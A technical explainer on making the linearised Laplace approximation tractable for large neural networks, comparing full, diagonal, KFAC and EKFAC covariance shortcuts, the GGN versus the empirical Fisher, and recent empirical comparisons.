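# Scaling the linearised Laplace approximation: parameter subsets, covariance structure and what each shortcut costs

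## The linearised Laplace approximation and why large networks need shortcuts

The linearised Laplace approximation puts error bars on a neural network's predictions after training has finished. It describes the uncertainty about the network's weights with a Gaussian distribution around their trained values, then calculates how much the outputs would vary as a result. The idea of replacing a complicated distribution with a Gaussian fitted at its peak goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century, and David MacKay first applied it to neural networks in 1992. The method needs only the trained network and its training data, and in regression the error bars are centred on the original predictions.

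Ordinary networks need such error bars because they often give high confidence to wrong answers, especially on inputs unlike their training data. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this by sorting the examples in standard regression datasets by one input variable, training on the outer two thirds and testing on the middle third. On two of the datasets, energy and naval, a plain network's average log-likelihood (the log-probability it gave to the true values) was dozens or hundreds of nats (natural-log units) lower than that of linearised Laplace.

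Those networks had one or two hidden layers of 50 units. The Gaussian's covariance matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so for a modern network it is too large to store. Every practical version therefore leaves out most of the weights, most of the correlations between them, or most directions in weight space, or gives up exactness.

### From weight decay to a Gaussian over the weights

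Write $w$ for the $D$ weights of a network and $f(x,w)$ for its $C$ outputs at input $x$. Ordinary training with weight decay minimises

$$\mathcal L(w)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_n,f(x_n,w)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures misfit on the $N$ training examples, using squared error for regression and cross-entropy for classification. The second penalises large weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) gives a Bayesian interpretation of this loss. The misfit is the negative log-probability of the data given the weights. The penalty is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior that gives each weight mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the prior precision (inverse variance). By Bayes' rule, $e^{-\mathcal L(w)}$ is proportional to the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data. The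 weights that minimise the loss therefore maximise the posterior, and are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, written $\hat w$.

A single point carries no information about how far the weights could move before the fit got noticeably worse. The curvature of the loss does. Around $\hat w$ a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathcal L(w)\approx\mathcal L(\hat w)+\tfrac12\,(w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w),$$

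where $H$ is the Hessian, the $D\times D$ matrix of second derivatives. The first-order term vanishes because the slope is zero at a minimum. Exponentiating the negative of this quadratic yields a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, so a direction in which the loss rises steeply gets a small variance and a flat direction gets a large one.

The exact Hessian of a network is expensive, and it can have negative eigenvalues, in which case no Gaussian exists. The chain rule splits each example's contribution into two parts:

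$$\nabla_w^2\,\ell_n=J_n^\top\Lambda_n J_n+\sum_{c=1}^{C}r_{n,c}\,\nabla_w^2 f_c(x_n,w).$$

Here $J_n$ is the $C\times D$ Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights at input $x_n$. The $C\times C$ matrix $\Lambda_n$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and the vector $r_n$ holds the first. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) keeps only the first part, summed over the data. It needs no second derivatives of the network and never has negative eigenvalues.

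One justification for dropping the second part is that a well-fitted network has residuals $r_n$ near zero. Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019) give this condition for the GGN to be accurate in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, find it unsatisfying because residuals of exactly zero would be unrealistic and a sign of overfitting. They prefer the other sufficient condition, that the network is linear in its weights, which also makes the second part zero. On that view, the GGN is the exact curvature of a different, simpler model.

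With the GGN in place of the data part of the Hessian, the precision matrix of the Gaussian is

$$P=\sum_{n=1}^{N}J_n^\top\Lambda_n J_n+\lambda I,$$

and the Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $P^{-1}$, with every weight and every correlation kept, is the full linearised Laplace posterior. Shortcuts try to match it. The matrix $P$ has an inverse at any setting of the weights, as Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax*, point out, which matters because real training seldom lands exactly on a minimum.

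In regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $\Lambda_n$ is $1/\sigma^2$, and each example adds precision along its own gradient. The sum adds no precision along a direction in weight space that changes no training output, so that direction keeps the prior's variance $1/\lambda$. In classification, $\Lambda_n$ is $\mathrm{diag}(p_n)-p_np_n^\top$, where $p_n$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities. This matrix shrinks towards zero as one probability approaches one, so training examples that the network classifies with near-certainty add very little precision.

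### Error bars from the linearised network

To carry the weight uncertainty over to the outputs, the method replaces the network by its first-order expansion around the MAP estimate:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)=f(x,\hat w)+J(x)\,(w-\hat w).$$

This function is linear in the weights but as curved as ever in the input $x$. A linear function of a Gaussian is again Gaussian, so the output at a new input $x_*$ has mean $f(x_*,\hat w)$ and covariance

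$$\Sigma(x_*)=J(x_*)\,P^{-1}J(x_*)^\top .$$

The diagonal entries of $\Sigma(x_*)$ are the predictive variances. For regression one adds the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to obtain the full error bar.

For example, the model $f=wx$ has one weight, and its Jacobian is $x$. With training inputs 1 and 2, noise variance 1 and prior precision 1, the posterior precision is $1+4+1=6$, so the predictive variance at $x_*$ is $x_*^2/6$. This is 1.5 at $x_*=3$ and zero at the origin, where the weight has no effect. The same calculation applies to a network with millions of weights, where the off-diagonal entries of $P^{-1}$ allow the effects of different weights to cancel or reinforce one another.

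Linearising the network works better than sampling weights from the Gaussian, running the original network with each sample and averaging the results. Neil Lawrence reported in his 2001 doctoral thesis that sampled Laplace predictions underfit severely. Foong and colleagues left the sampled version out of their plot of a one-dimensional problem because its error bars would have filled the whole figure. They called it surprising that linearising, an additional approximation, helped. MacKay had already linearised in 1992 because it conveniently gave closed-form answers.

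Immer and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a toy example. The labels are 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and the model has two weights, $f(x)=5\tanh(wx+b)$. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as a near-exact reference, shows that the true posterior contains only positive slopes $w$. The Laplace Gaussian is symmetric around its peak, so it puts some mass on negative slopes. Using a sample with a negative slope in the original network reverses the prediction, putting class 1 on the left. The same sample does far less damage in the linearised model. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $w$ is $5x/\cosh^2(wx+b)$, which is close to zero wherever the tanh has saturated, so predictions far from the step hardly change.

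The Gaussian, then, is a poor description of the original network's posterior and a good one of something else. Khan and colleagues proved what that something is: a linear model with the Jacobian as its features,

$$\tilde y=J(x)\,w+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\Lambda^{-1}),\qquad w\sim\mathcal N(0,\lambda^{-1}I),$$

fitted to adjusted targets $\tilde y_n=J_n\hat w-\Lambda_n^{-1}r_n$ (wherever $\Lambda_n$ has an inverse). The proof is short. Standard formulas for linear regression give this model the posterior precision $P$ and the posterior mean

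$$P^{-1}\sum_n J_n^\top\Lambda_n\tilde y_n=P^{-1}\Big(\sum_n J_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_n\,\hat w-\sum_n J_n^\top r_n\Big).$$

At the minimum of the training loss the gradient is zero, so $\sum_n J_n^\top r_n=-\lambda\hat w$. The bracket becomes $P\hat w$ and the mean is $\hat w$. Immer and colleagues concluded that, because using the GGN amounts to doing inference in the linearised model, predictions should use that model too. For regression with Gaussian noise, the Gaussian approximation is the linearised model's exact posterior. In classification it is still approximate, but the posterior it approximates has a single peak.

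Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, notes that the procedure uses the data twice, once to train the network whose Jacobian supplies the features and once to fit the linear model on top. One would expect this to make the error bars too narrow, and he finds it somewhat surprising that it does not. He guesses that this is because the network's weights come from their own training loss and not from maximising the linear model's marginal likelihood (the probability it gives to the data after averaging over the weights). The expansion itself is also a concern. Foong and colleagues ran their Laplace experiments with smooth tanh units only, because ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, caused problems with linearisation. Later work applied the method to ReLU networks with good results, but a first-order expansion is accurate only where the network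 is roughly linear.

### Classification, confidence and the measures of quality

In classification the $C$ outputs are logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Averaging a softmax over a Gaussian has no closed-form solution. The usual way out is the probit approximation, whose name comes from the two-class case, where one swaps the logistic curve for the similar-looking cumulative Gaussian (the probit function) and the integral becomes solvable. Its extension to many classes is

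$$p(y_*=c)\approx\operatorname{softmax}_c\!\left(\frac{f(x_*,\hat w)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\operatorname{diag}\Sigma(x_*)}}\right),$$

with the division done separately for each logit. Uncertainty pulls logits towards zero and so pulls probabilities towards even odds. In a two-class problem with a single logit of 3, the MAP network gives a probability of 0.95. A predictive variance of 4 reduces it to 0.87.

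In that two-class case the predicted class cannot change, because dividing the logit by a positive number leaves its sign alone. With more classes it can change, because each logit has its own variance and close classes can swap places. Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020) therefore slightly overstate the result in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* when they say that the class boundaries equal those of the MAP network exactly. For example, logits of 2.0 and 1.9 with variances of 1.0 and 0.5 become 1.69 and 1.74 after scaling, so the second class wins. This swap is partly due to the formula, since subtracting 1.95 from both logits leaves the MAP probabilities unchanged but gives scaled values of 0.04 and −0.05, so the first class wins again. Weber and colleagues list variants that scale the differences between pairs of logits, where a common shift cancels.

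Such swaps in the predicted class happen only when the top classes are nearly tied, and Daxberger and colleagues found the same classification error as the MAP network in their image experiments. A shortcut to the covariance matrix changes $\Sigma(x_*)$ but not $f(x_*,\hat w)$, so the resulting error shows up almost entirely in the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer on test data; lower is better.
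- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy across the groups; lower is better.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly picked familiar one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Immer and colleagues measured the gap between sampling and linearising with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both methods used the same type of Gaussian, whose covariance was already a shortcut that kept correlations only within each layer. The researchers chose the prior precision separately for each method on validation data, so a badly set width does not explain the result. For AUROC, the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers and the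 uncertainty score was the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The table also includes the remedy that Ritter, Botev and Barber proposed in 2018, which keeps the original network but narrows the Gaussian before sampling.

| Prediction on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate alone | 80.92% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| Sampled weights, original network | 21.74% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
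| Sampled weights, narrowed Gaussian | 80.78% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linearised network | 81.37% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |

Sampling ruined the classifier's predictions, leaving an NLL of 2.114, not far from the $\ln 10\approx2.303$ of uniform guessing over ten classes. The calibration error still looks tolerable because the network is right a fifth of the time and its confidence is about that high. This is a good reason not to read ECE by itself.

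Linearisation looks weaker in the rest of the table than in the first comparison. Compared with the plain MAP network, it improved NLL by less than the spread between runs and made ECE slightly worse, though it was clearly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The narrowed Gaussian did better on NLL and ECE without any linearisation, so sampling can work if the distribution is shrunk first, but the resulting Gaussian no longer follows from the model. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the linearised network did better than both sampled versions on all four measures.

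The gap remains without the layer-wise shortcut. On eight small tabular tasks, where the full matrix fits in memory, Immer and colleagues found that the linearised network always had a lower NLL than the sampled one. On handwritten digit recognition, the linearised network scored 0.250 and the sampled one 0.875, though the plain MAP network beat both with 0.094. Weber and colleagues found the same pattern on a toy regression problem. With the full matrix and settings tuned for NLL by gradient descent, the linearised network scored 0.51 and the sampled one 3.44. When they kept only the diagonal of the matrix, each prediction method won under two of the four tuning procedures, so the case for linearising is strongest where the covariance is most accurate.

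### What the full matrix costs

The matrix $P$ has $D^2$ entries, and inverting it by standard methods takes on the order of $D^3$ operations. This is manageable for small networks, such as one with 2,600 weights, where the matrix takes 27 megabytes at four bytes per entry. At 40,000 weights it takes 6.4 gigabytes. Daxberger and colleagues put the practical limit for full inference on commercial hardware at around ten thousand weights.

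Their main example is ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier that is small by today's standards. It has 11,168,000 weights, so the full matrix has about $1.25\times10^{14}$ entries and takes up about 500 terabytes. Exploiting the matrix's symmetry would halve the storage, but it would still be impractical. If the matrix fitted in memory, inverting it would take about $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations, or about sixteen days on a machine that sustains $10^{15}$ operations per second.

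One can instead invert a matrix with one row for each output of each training example. This gives the same predictive variance, but the computation grows with $(NC)^3$ instead of $D^3$. For a small dataset, this takes much less computation. ImageNet, the benchmark that Antorán Cabiscol targets, has 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, so the matrix has 1.2 billion rows and takes even more computation to invert than the original one.

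The size of $P$ also limits what experiments can establish. A shortcut can be judged by its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictive variance matches that of the full linearised Laplace posterior, or by its predictive quality on test data, measured by NLL, calibration error and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody can form $P$ for a ResNet-18, so direct checks of fidelity against the exact matrix come from networks with thousands of weights, and most of the evidence at larger scale concerns predictive quality. A shortcut with low fidelity could still, by luck, predict better than the full posterior, which is itself an approximation.

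Storage is the largest problem but not the only one. Standard deep learning software computes the gradient of only one output per backward pass through the network, so the Jacobian at one input takes $C$ passes. For ResNet-18, this Jacobian fills about 450 megabytes per image with ten classes and about 45 gigabytes with a thousand. Daxberger and colleagues say this rules out plain linearised Laplace for classification with very many classes and for segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. Software that multiplies by the GGN without writing out the Jacobians makes fitting easier, but the predictive variance at each new input still involves $J(x_*)$. The width of the error bars also depends heavily on the prior precision $\lambda$, so users typically repeat the inversion and the predictions for a range of values and keep the one that scores best on held-out data.

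## All weights with a simplified covariance: diagonal and Kronecker-factored curvature

One way to shrink $P$ is to keep every weight uncertain and store a simpler matrix in its place. Nobody knows in advance which layers the training data has determined well, so a method that treats some layers as certain may discard the uncertainty that matters at an unfamiliar input. Fitting also takes little compute, because one pass over the training data collects all the curvature statistics.

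The diagonal approximation drops all correlations between weights. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) drops the correlations between layers and compresses those within each layer.

### Keeping only the diagonal

The diagonal version is two years older than MacKay's work. In 1990 Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, wanted error bars for a network that read handwritten digits. They put a Gaussian around the trained weights whose width along each weight depended on the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight alone. The variance of output $j$ is then a single sum over weights,

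$$\sigma_j^2=\sum_i\frac{\gamma_{j,i}^2}{\beta h_{ii}},$$

where $\gamma_{j,i}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to weight $i$, $h_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss, and $\beta$ is a scale factor for overall confidence in the training data. They conceded in a footnote that $\beta$ was harder to measure than they would have liked.

The modern version likewise replaces $P$ by its diagonal, so for a network with one output the predictive variance at $x_*$ is $\sum_i J_i(x_*)^2/P_{ii}$. The prior only adds $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry. For the image classifier ResNet-18, the full matrix would take about 500 terabytes, while the diagonal takes 45 megabytes and can be inverted with one division per weight. Software can build the diagonal by summing squared gradients over the data. The *laplax* library of Weber and colleagues instead multiplies the curvature matrix by one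 basis vector at a time, which takes one matrix-vector product per weight and so suits only small networks.

A network with two weights shows what goes missing. Let $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, with both weights equal to 1 after training, and suppose there are 100 training examples at $x=1$, noise variance 1 and prior precision 1. The derivatives with respect to the two weights are equal, so

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix}.$$

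The data determine the product of the weights well but barely constrain how it is split between them, because raising one weight and lowering the other leaves the output nearly unchanged. The full posterior therefore gives each weight a variance of 0.50 and a strong negative correlation with the other, which yields a predictive variance of 0.010 at $x=1$. The diagonal approximation gives each weight a variance of only 0.0099 and no correlation, which yields a predictive variance of 0.020. Its weight variances are about fifty times too small, yet its predictive variance is twice too large. Underestimating the weight variances lowers the predictive variance and dropping the negative correlation raises it, so the two errors partly cancel here, but in a larger network the predictive variance can be too high or too low.

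MacKay advised against the diagonal approximation in 1992. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Farquhar, Smith and Gal as a counterargument. That paper argued that sufficiently deep networks can do without correlated weights, because multiplying several matrices with independent random entries produces a matrix whose entries depend on one another. Depth can therefore supply the correlations that each layer lacks. This argument supports the existence of a good diagonal Gaussian for a deep network, but the Laplace method does not search for one. It uses the diagonal of $P$, which in the example above is a poor choice for the weights.

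### KFAC for one linear layer

Martens and Grosse introduced KFAC in 2015 to speed up training, and Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) applied it to the Laplace approximation in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*. KFAC relies on structure already present in the curvature of a linear layer.

Take a layer inside the network that turns $p$ inputs $a$ into $m$ outputs $z=Wa$, and let $B$ be the $C\times m$ matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to $z$. With the columns of $W$ stacked into one long vector, the Jacobian with respect to this layer's weights is $a^\top\otimes B$. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two small ones by replacing each entry $A_{ij}$ of the first with the block $A_{ij}G$, where $G$ is the second. Kronecker products multiply factor by factor, so training example $n$ contributes

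$$(a_n\otimes B_n^\top)\,\Lambda_n\,(a_n^\top\otimes B_n)=\underbrace{a_na_n^\top}_{A_n}\otimes\underbrace{B_n^\top\Lambda_nB_n}_{G_n}$$

to the layer's block of the GGN. The $p\times p$ matrix $A_n$ describes the layer's input on that example, and the $m\times m$ matrix $G_n$ describes how sensitive the loss is to the layer's output. Nothing up to this point is approximate.

The trouble starts with the sum over examples. A sum of Kronecker products is in general not a Kronecker product, as *S2O* (2026), which uses this kind of Laplace approximation in training against adversarial inputs, notes as the reason for approximating. One would have to store the whole block to accumulate it. KFAC replaces the average of the products by the product of the averages:

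$$\sum_{n=1}^NA_n\otimes G_n\;\approx\;N\Big(\frac1N\sum_nA_n\Big)\otimes\Big(\frac1N\sum_nG_n\Big)=A\otimes G,$$

with $A$ the mean of the $A_n$ and $G$ the sum of the $G_n$. The error is $\sum_n(A_n-\bar A)\otimes(G_n-\bar G)$, where bars denote averages. It contains the covariances, across the training set, between the entries of $A_n$ and those of $G_n$. The approximation is therefore exact when those covariances are zero, and in particular when either matrix is the same for every example. That holds in the final layer of a regression network with constant noise, where $B_n$ is the identity and $\Lambda_n$ is $1/\sigma^2$ throughout. It also holds in every layer of a network with no nonlinearities, trained on squared error.

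KFAC's assumption that $A_n$ and $G_n$ are uncorrelated fails in the final layer of a classifier. There $G_n$ equals $\Lambda_n$, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident, and confident examples often produce large activations. For example, a layer might have one weight and two training examples, one with $A_n=4$ and $G_n=0.1$, the other with both equal to 1. The data then contribute $4\times0.1+1\times1=1.4$ to the true precision. KFAC multiplies the averages of $A_n$ and $G_n$ instead, which gives $2\times2.5\times0.55=2.75$, nearly double.

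A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full block has about 69 billion entries and takes 275 gigabytes at four bytes each. The two Kronecker factors are 512 by 512 matrices that together take about 2 megabytes, twice what the diagonal needs. Inverting their Kronecker product only requires inverting the two factors, because $(A\otimes G)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes G^{-1}$.

KFAC needs more memory relative to a layer's weights when the layer's input and output sizes are very different. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and its input factor takes 2.5 gigabytes, six times the memory of the layer's weights. This is one reason *BayesQ* (2025), a method that uses Laplace posteriors to decide how coarsely to round a network's weights, reserves KFAC for sensitive blocks of medium size. It uses the diagonal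 by default and a low-rank matrix plus a diagonal for very wide layers.

The factors also simplify prediction. Leaving the prior aside for a moment, a layer adds the following to the predictive variance of a single output:

$$\big(a_*^\top A^{-1}a_*\big)\,\big(b_*G^{-1}b_*^\top\big),$$

where $a_*$ is the input that reaches the layer when the network processes $x_*$, and $b_*$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $z$. The first bracket is large when the layer receives an input unlike those it received in training. The second is large when the output depends on directions of $z$ that had little effect on the training loss. The total variance is the sum of these terms over all layers, and the sum is where KFAC gives up cross-layer correlation. In the two-weight network above each weight is a layer of its own, so KFAC makes the same mistake as the diagonal.

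### Adding the prior

The precision of a layer should be $A\otimes G+\lambda I$, and this sum is not a Kronecker product either. Ritter and colleagues kept the product form by adding a share of the prior to each factor. Multiplied out, their matrix is

$$(A+\sqrt\lambda I)\otimes(G+\sqrt\lambda I)=A\otimes G+\lambda I+\sqrt\lambda\,(A\otimes I+I\otimes G).$$

The square roots ensure that the prior enters only once, but the last term is not part of the correct precision. It is positive semi-definite, so it can only raise the precision and shrink the variance. Along a direction where $A$ has eigenvalue 10 and $G$ has eigenvalue 0.01, with $\lambda=1$, the correct precision is $10\times0.01+1=1.1$, but the factored version gives $11\times1.01\approx11.1$, about ten times too much.

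The size of the extra term also depends on how the scale is split between $A$ and $G$, which is arbitrary. Multiplying $A$ by ten and dividing $G$ by ten leaves $A\otimes G$ unchanged, yet the factored precision in this example rises from 11.1 to 101. Even the best scaling for this one direction gives 1.7, which is still too high. Choosing $\lambda$ on validation data, as Ritter and colleagues did, can hide part of the error by selecting a smaller $\lambda$, but a single $\lambda$ cannot correct every direction at once. Daxberger and colleagues call the factored prior a potentially crude approximation.

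Immer and colleagues removed the problem in their paper on local linearisation by computing the eigenvectors of the two factors. Write $A=U_AS_AU_A^\top$ and $G=U_GS_GU_G^\top$, with eigenvectors in the columns of the $U$ matrices and eigenvalues on the diagonals of the $S$ matrices. The identity matrix looks the same in every orthonormal basis, so

$$A\otimes G+\lambda I=(U_A\otimes U_G)\,(S_A\otimes S_G+\lambda I)\,(U_A\otimes U_G)^\top$$

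holds exactly. The middle matrix is diagonal, and inverting it takes one division per weight. The eigenvectors cost about as much as inverting the factors and need computing only once. Trying a new prior precision then means adding a different number to the same list of eigenvalues, which takes much of the expense out of tuning $\lambda$.

### Better eigenvalues and exact diagonals

The decomposition also shows where KFAC's remaining error within a layer sits. Its eigenvalues are products of one eigenvalue of $A$ and one of $G$. The true curvature of the block along the same directions is generally different, because the products ignore how inputs and gradients vary together. George, Laurent and colleagues proposed eigenvalue-corrected KFAC, or EKFAC, in 2018. It keeps the directions $U=U_A\otimes U_G$ and measures the curvature along each one directly:

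$$s_k=\sum_{n=1}^N\big[U^\top(A_n\otimes G_n)\,U\big]_{kk}.$$

Among all matrices with these eigenvectors, the one with eigenvalues $s_k$ is closest to the true block, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. In the single-weight example above, it recovers the correct 1.4. Computing the $s_k$ takes a second pass over the data, because the first pass is needed to find the eigenvectors. Storing them adds one number per weight, which brings the 512 by 512 layer to about 3 megabytes. The prior can still be added exactly.

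EKFAC cannot correct wrong directions, and Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this limitation in *Better Hessians Matter*. They trained small tanh networks on 1,617 handwritten digit images of 8 by 8 pixels and moved from the exact Hessian to KFAC one simplification at a time. At each stage, they multiplied gradients by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian. An exact inverse would return the original gradient, so they recorded how far the result was from it. The table gives each step's share of the total error for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

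| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| GGN to one block per layer | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| Layer blocks to EKFAC | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% |
| EKFAC to KFAC | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that KFAC's eigenvalues account for most of the error, which is true over their whole set of experiments. But Laplace approximations start from a fully trained network, and in the last column the larger share of the error comes from wrong eigenvectors, which correcting the eigenvalues cannot fix. The experiment also concerned influence functions, which estimate how removing a training example would change a prediction, and it used no prior. In a Laplace approximation, $\lambda$ sets a lower bound on every eigenvalue, so errors in very small eigenvalues matter much less than in this experiment.

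Dropping the cross-layer blocks contributed little in these networks, though its share roughly doubled as depth grew from one layer to eight. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, in linear models and networks with one hidden layer, the off-diagonal blocks at random initialisation become negligible relative to the diagonal ones as the number of outputs grows. They warn that this need not carry over to deeper networks. They also note that in ReLU networks each layer's block of the GGN equals the same block of the exact Hessian, because the output is piecewise linear in the weights of any single layer. A method that discards the cross-layer blocks therefore loses nothing further by using the GGN instead of the exact Hessian.

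Lee, Humt and colleagues took a different route in 2020 with what they called a sparse information form. The information matrix is another name for the precision matrix, and they store a simplified version of it and leave the covariance alone. As Daxberger and colleagues describe the method, it keeps only the $k$ largest eigenvalues of the EKFAC block, which gives a low-rank matrix $F_k$, and then swaps in the correct diagonal:

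$$F\approx F_k+\operatorname{diag}(F)-\operatorname{diag}(F_k),$$

where $F$ is the layer's true block. The exact diagonal is cheap to compute, so there is no reason to accept KFAC's version of it. The approximation then affects only the off-diagonal entries, and both storage and computation fall below KFAC's. One weakness is that the corrected matrix can have a negative eigenvalue. If the true block is $\operatorname{diag}(1,0)$ and the single direction kept is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the formula gives a matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 0 and off-diagonal entries 0.25, whose smaller eigenvalue is about −0.06. The prior precision has to exceed 0.06 before this describes a Gaussian at all.

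### Layers that use the same weights many times

The derivation assumed that each example passes through the layer once. In a convolutional layer the same weights act on every patch of the image, and in an attention layer, the main component of a transformer, the same matrices act on every token (a word or piece of a word). If the layer acts on $R$ positions with inputs $a_{n,r}$, the Jacobian becomes the sum $\sum_r a_{n,r}^\top\otimes B_{n,r}$, and the contribution of one example to the GGN is

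$$\sum_{r=1}^R\sum_{s=1}^R a_{n,r}a_{n,s}^\top\otimes B_{n,r}^\top\Lambda_nB_{n,s}.$$

One example now contributes $R^2$ Kronecker products. In 2023, Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues described two ways to reduce them to a single pair of factors, each suited to a different kind of network.

KFAC-expand treats every position as a separate training example. It drops the terms with $r\neq s$ and applies ordinary KFAC to the $NR$ remaining terms. This suits networks that make a prediction at every position, such as a language model that predicts the next token. The dropped terms would be zero if no information passed between positions.

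KFAC-reduce suits networks that combine the positions before making one prediction, such as an image classifier that averages over patches. It replaces the sum in the Jacobian with $\frac1R\big(\sum_ra_{n,r}\big)^\top\otimes\big(\sum_rB_{n,r}\big)$ and then treats the layer as an ordinary one. The replacement is exact when every position has the same $B_{n,r}$. KFAC-reduce also takes less computation than KFAC-expand, because it forms one outer product per image instead of one per patch. A transformer that cuts an image into 16-pixel squares commonly has 196 patches.

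Each version is exact for a linear network trained on squared error that handles positions the way that version assumes. Attention layers mix positions nonlinearly, so neither version is exact for a transformer. The choice still matters when fitting a Laplace approximation to a transformer, because the two versions produce different factors from the same data and weights.

### The GGN and the empirical Fisher

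The factor $G$ needs the matrix $\Lambda_n$, and a popular shortcut here changes the meaning of the result. For the usual squared-error and cross-entropy losses, the GGN equals the Fisher information matrix,

$$F=\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim p(y\mid f(x_n,\hat w))}\big[g_n(\hat y)\,g_n(\hat y)^\top\big],$$

where $g_n(\hat y)$ is the gradient of the loss on input $x_n$ with label $\hat y$. The label in this formula comes from the network's own predicted distribution. The empirical Fisher uses the label in the training set instead. That is tempting because training computes those gradients anyway, but Daxberger and colleagues are careful to call it a distinct matrix.

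In the notation of the linearised model, the GGN weights each example by $\Lambda_n$, and the empirical Fisher weights it by $r_nr_n^\top$, the outer product of the residuals. In regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the empirical Fisher therefore multiplies each example's GGN contribution by its squared error divided by $\sigma^2$. A point that the network fits perfectly adds no precision, and a point three standard deviations off adds nine times as much as it would under the GGN. A network that fits all its training data exactly would have a posterior equal to its prior.

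Classification shows the same distortion. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the example's weight is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$ in the GGN and $0.01^2=0.0001$ in the empirical Fisher. If the correct label is instead the unlikely one, the GGN weight stays at 0.0099 and the empirical weight becomes 0.98. The empirical weights average 0.0099 if labels occur in the proportions the network predicts, so the two matrices agree when the predictions are calibrated and the data plentiful, but an overfitted network satisfies neither condition on its training set.

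Getting the right curvature matrix takes little computation. One can run a backward pass for each output, or draw one label at random from the network's prediction and run a single pass, which gives a noisy but unbiased estimate. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, relates each variant of KFAC to the curvature matrix it approximates, so that programmers can test their code against that matrix.

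Recent papers still conflate the empirical Fisher with the GGN. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026), which fits a KFAC Laplace approximation to object detectors, describes the GGN as "equivalently the (empirical) Fisher information matrix" and then defines it with gradients at the training labels. *BayesQ* lists the two matrices as interchangeable options. A comparison between a diagonal and a Kronecker-factored posterior means little if one uses the empirical Fisher and the other uses the GGN.

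### Tests and uses since 2025

Diagonal and Kronecker-factored covariances are increasingly used on smaller sets of weights. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) adapts a pretrained model by training one small $r\times r$ matrix per layer, and even the joint covariance of these matrices is too large to store. The paper therefore offers a diagonal approximation with $r^2$ numbers per layer and a Kronecker-factored one that also captures correlations within each layer. In *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the Laplace baselines for CIFAR-scale image classifiers apply KFAC only to the last layer, for tractability. The original argument for KFAC was that it made inference over every weight feasible, so using it on the last layer alone abandons the aim of keeping all layers uncertain.

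Fewer papers compare the two structures directly. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) fitted both to the second-to-last layer of E5, a model that turns text into vectors, and found that KFAC used considerably more computing resources without measurably improving the uncertainty estimates. Extending the approximation to more layers also brought almost no improvement. These results count against using richer structure in that setting, but a comparison on one layer cannot show how much ignoring correlations between layers degrades the estimates.

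Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, compared each method's predicted Gaussian over a classifier's ten logits with the full posterior's. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On a convolutional network with 11,878 weights, trained on Fashion-MNIST, the average divergence was 5.25 for the diagonal and 0.98 for KFAC. On a network with 672,890 weights, trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.36 for the diagonal and 0.39 for KFAC. On the smaller network, test scores differed far less than the divergences did.

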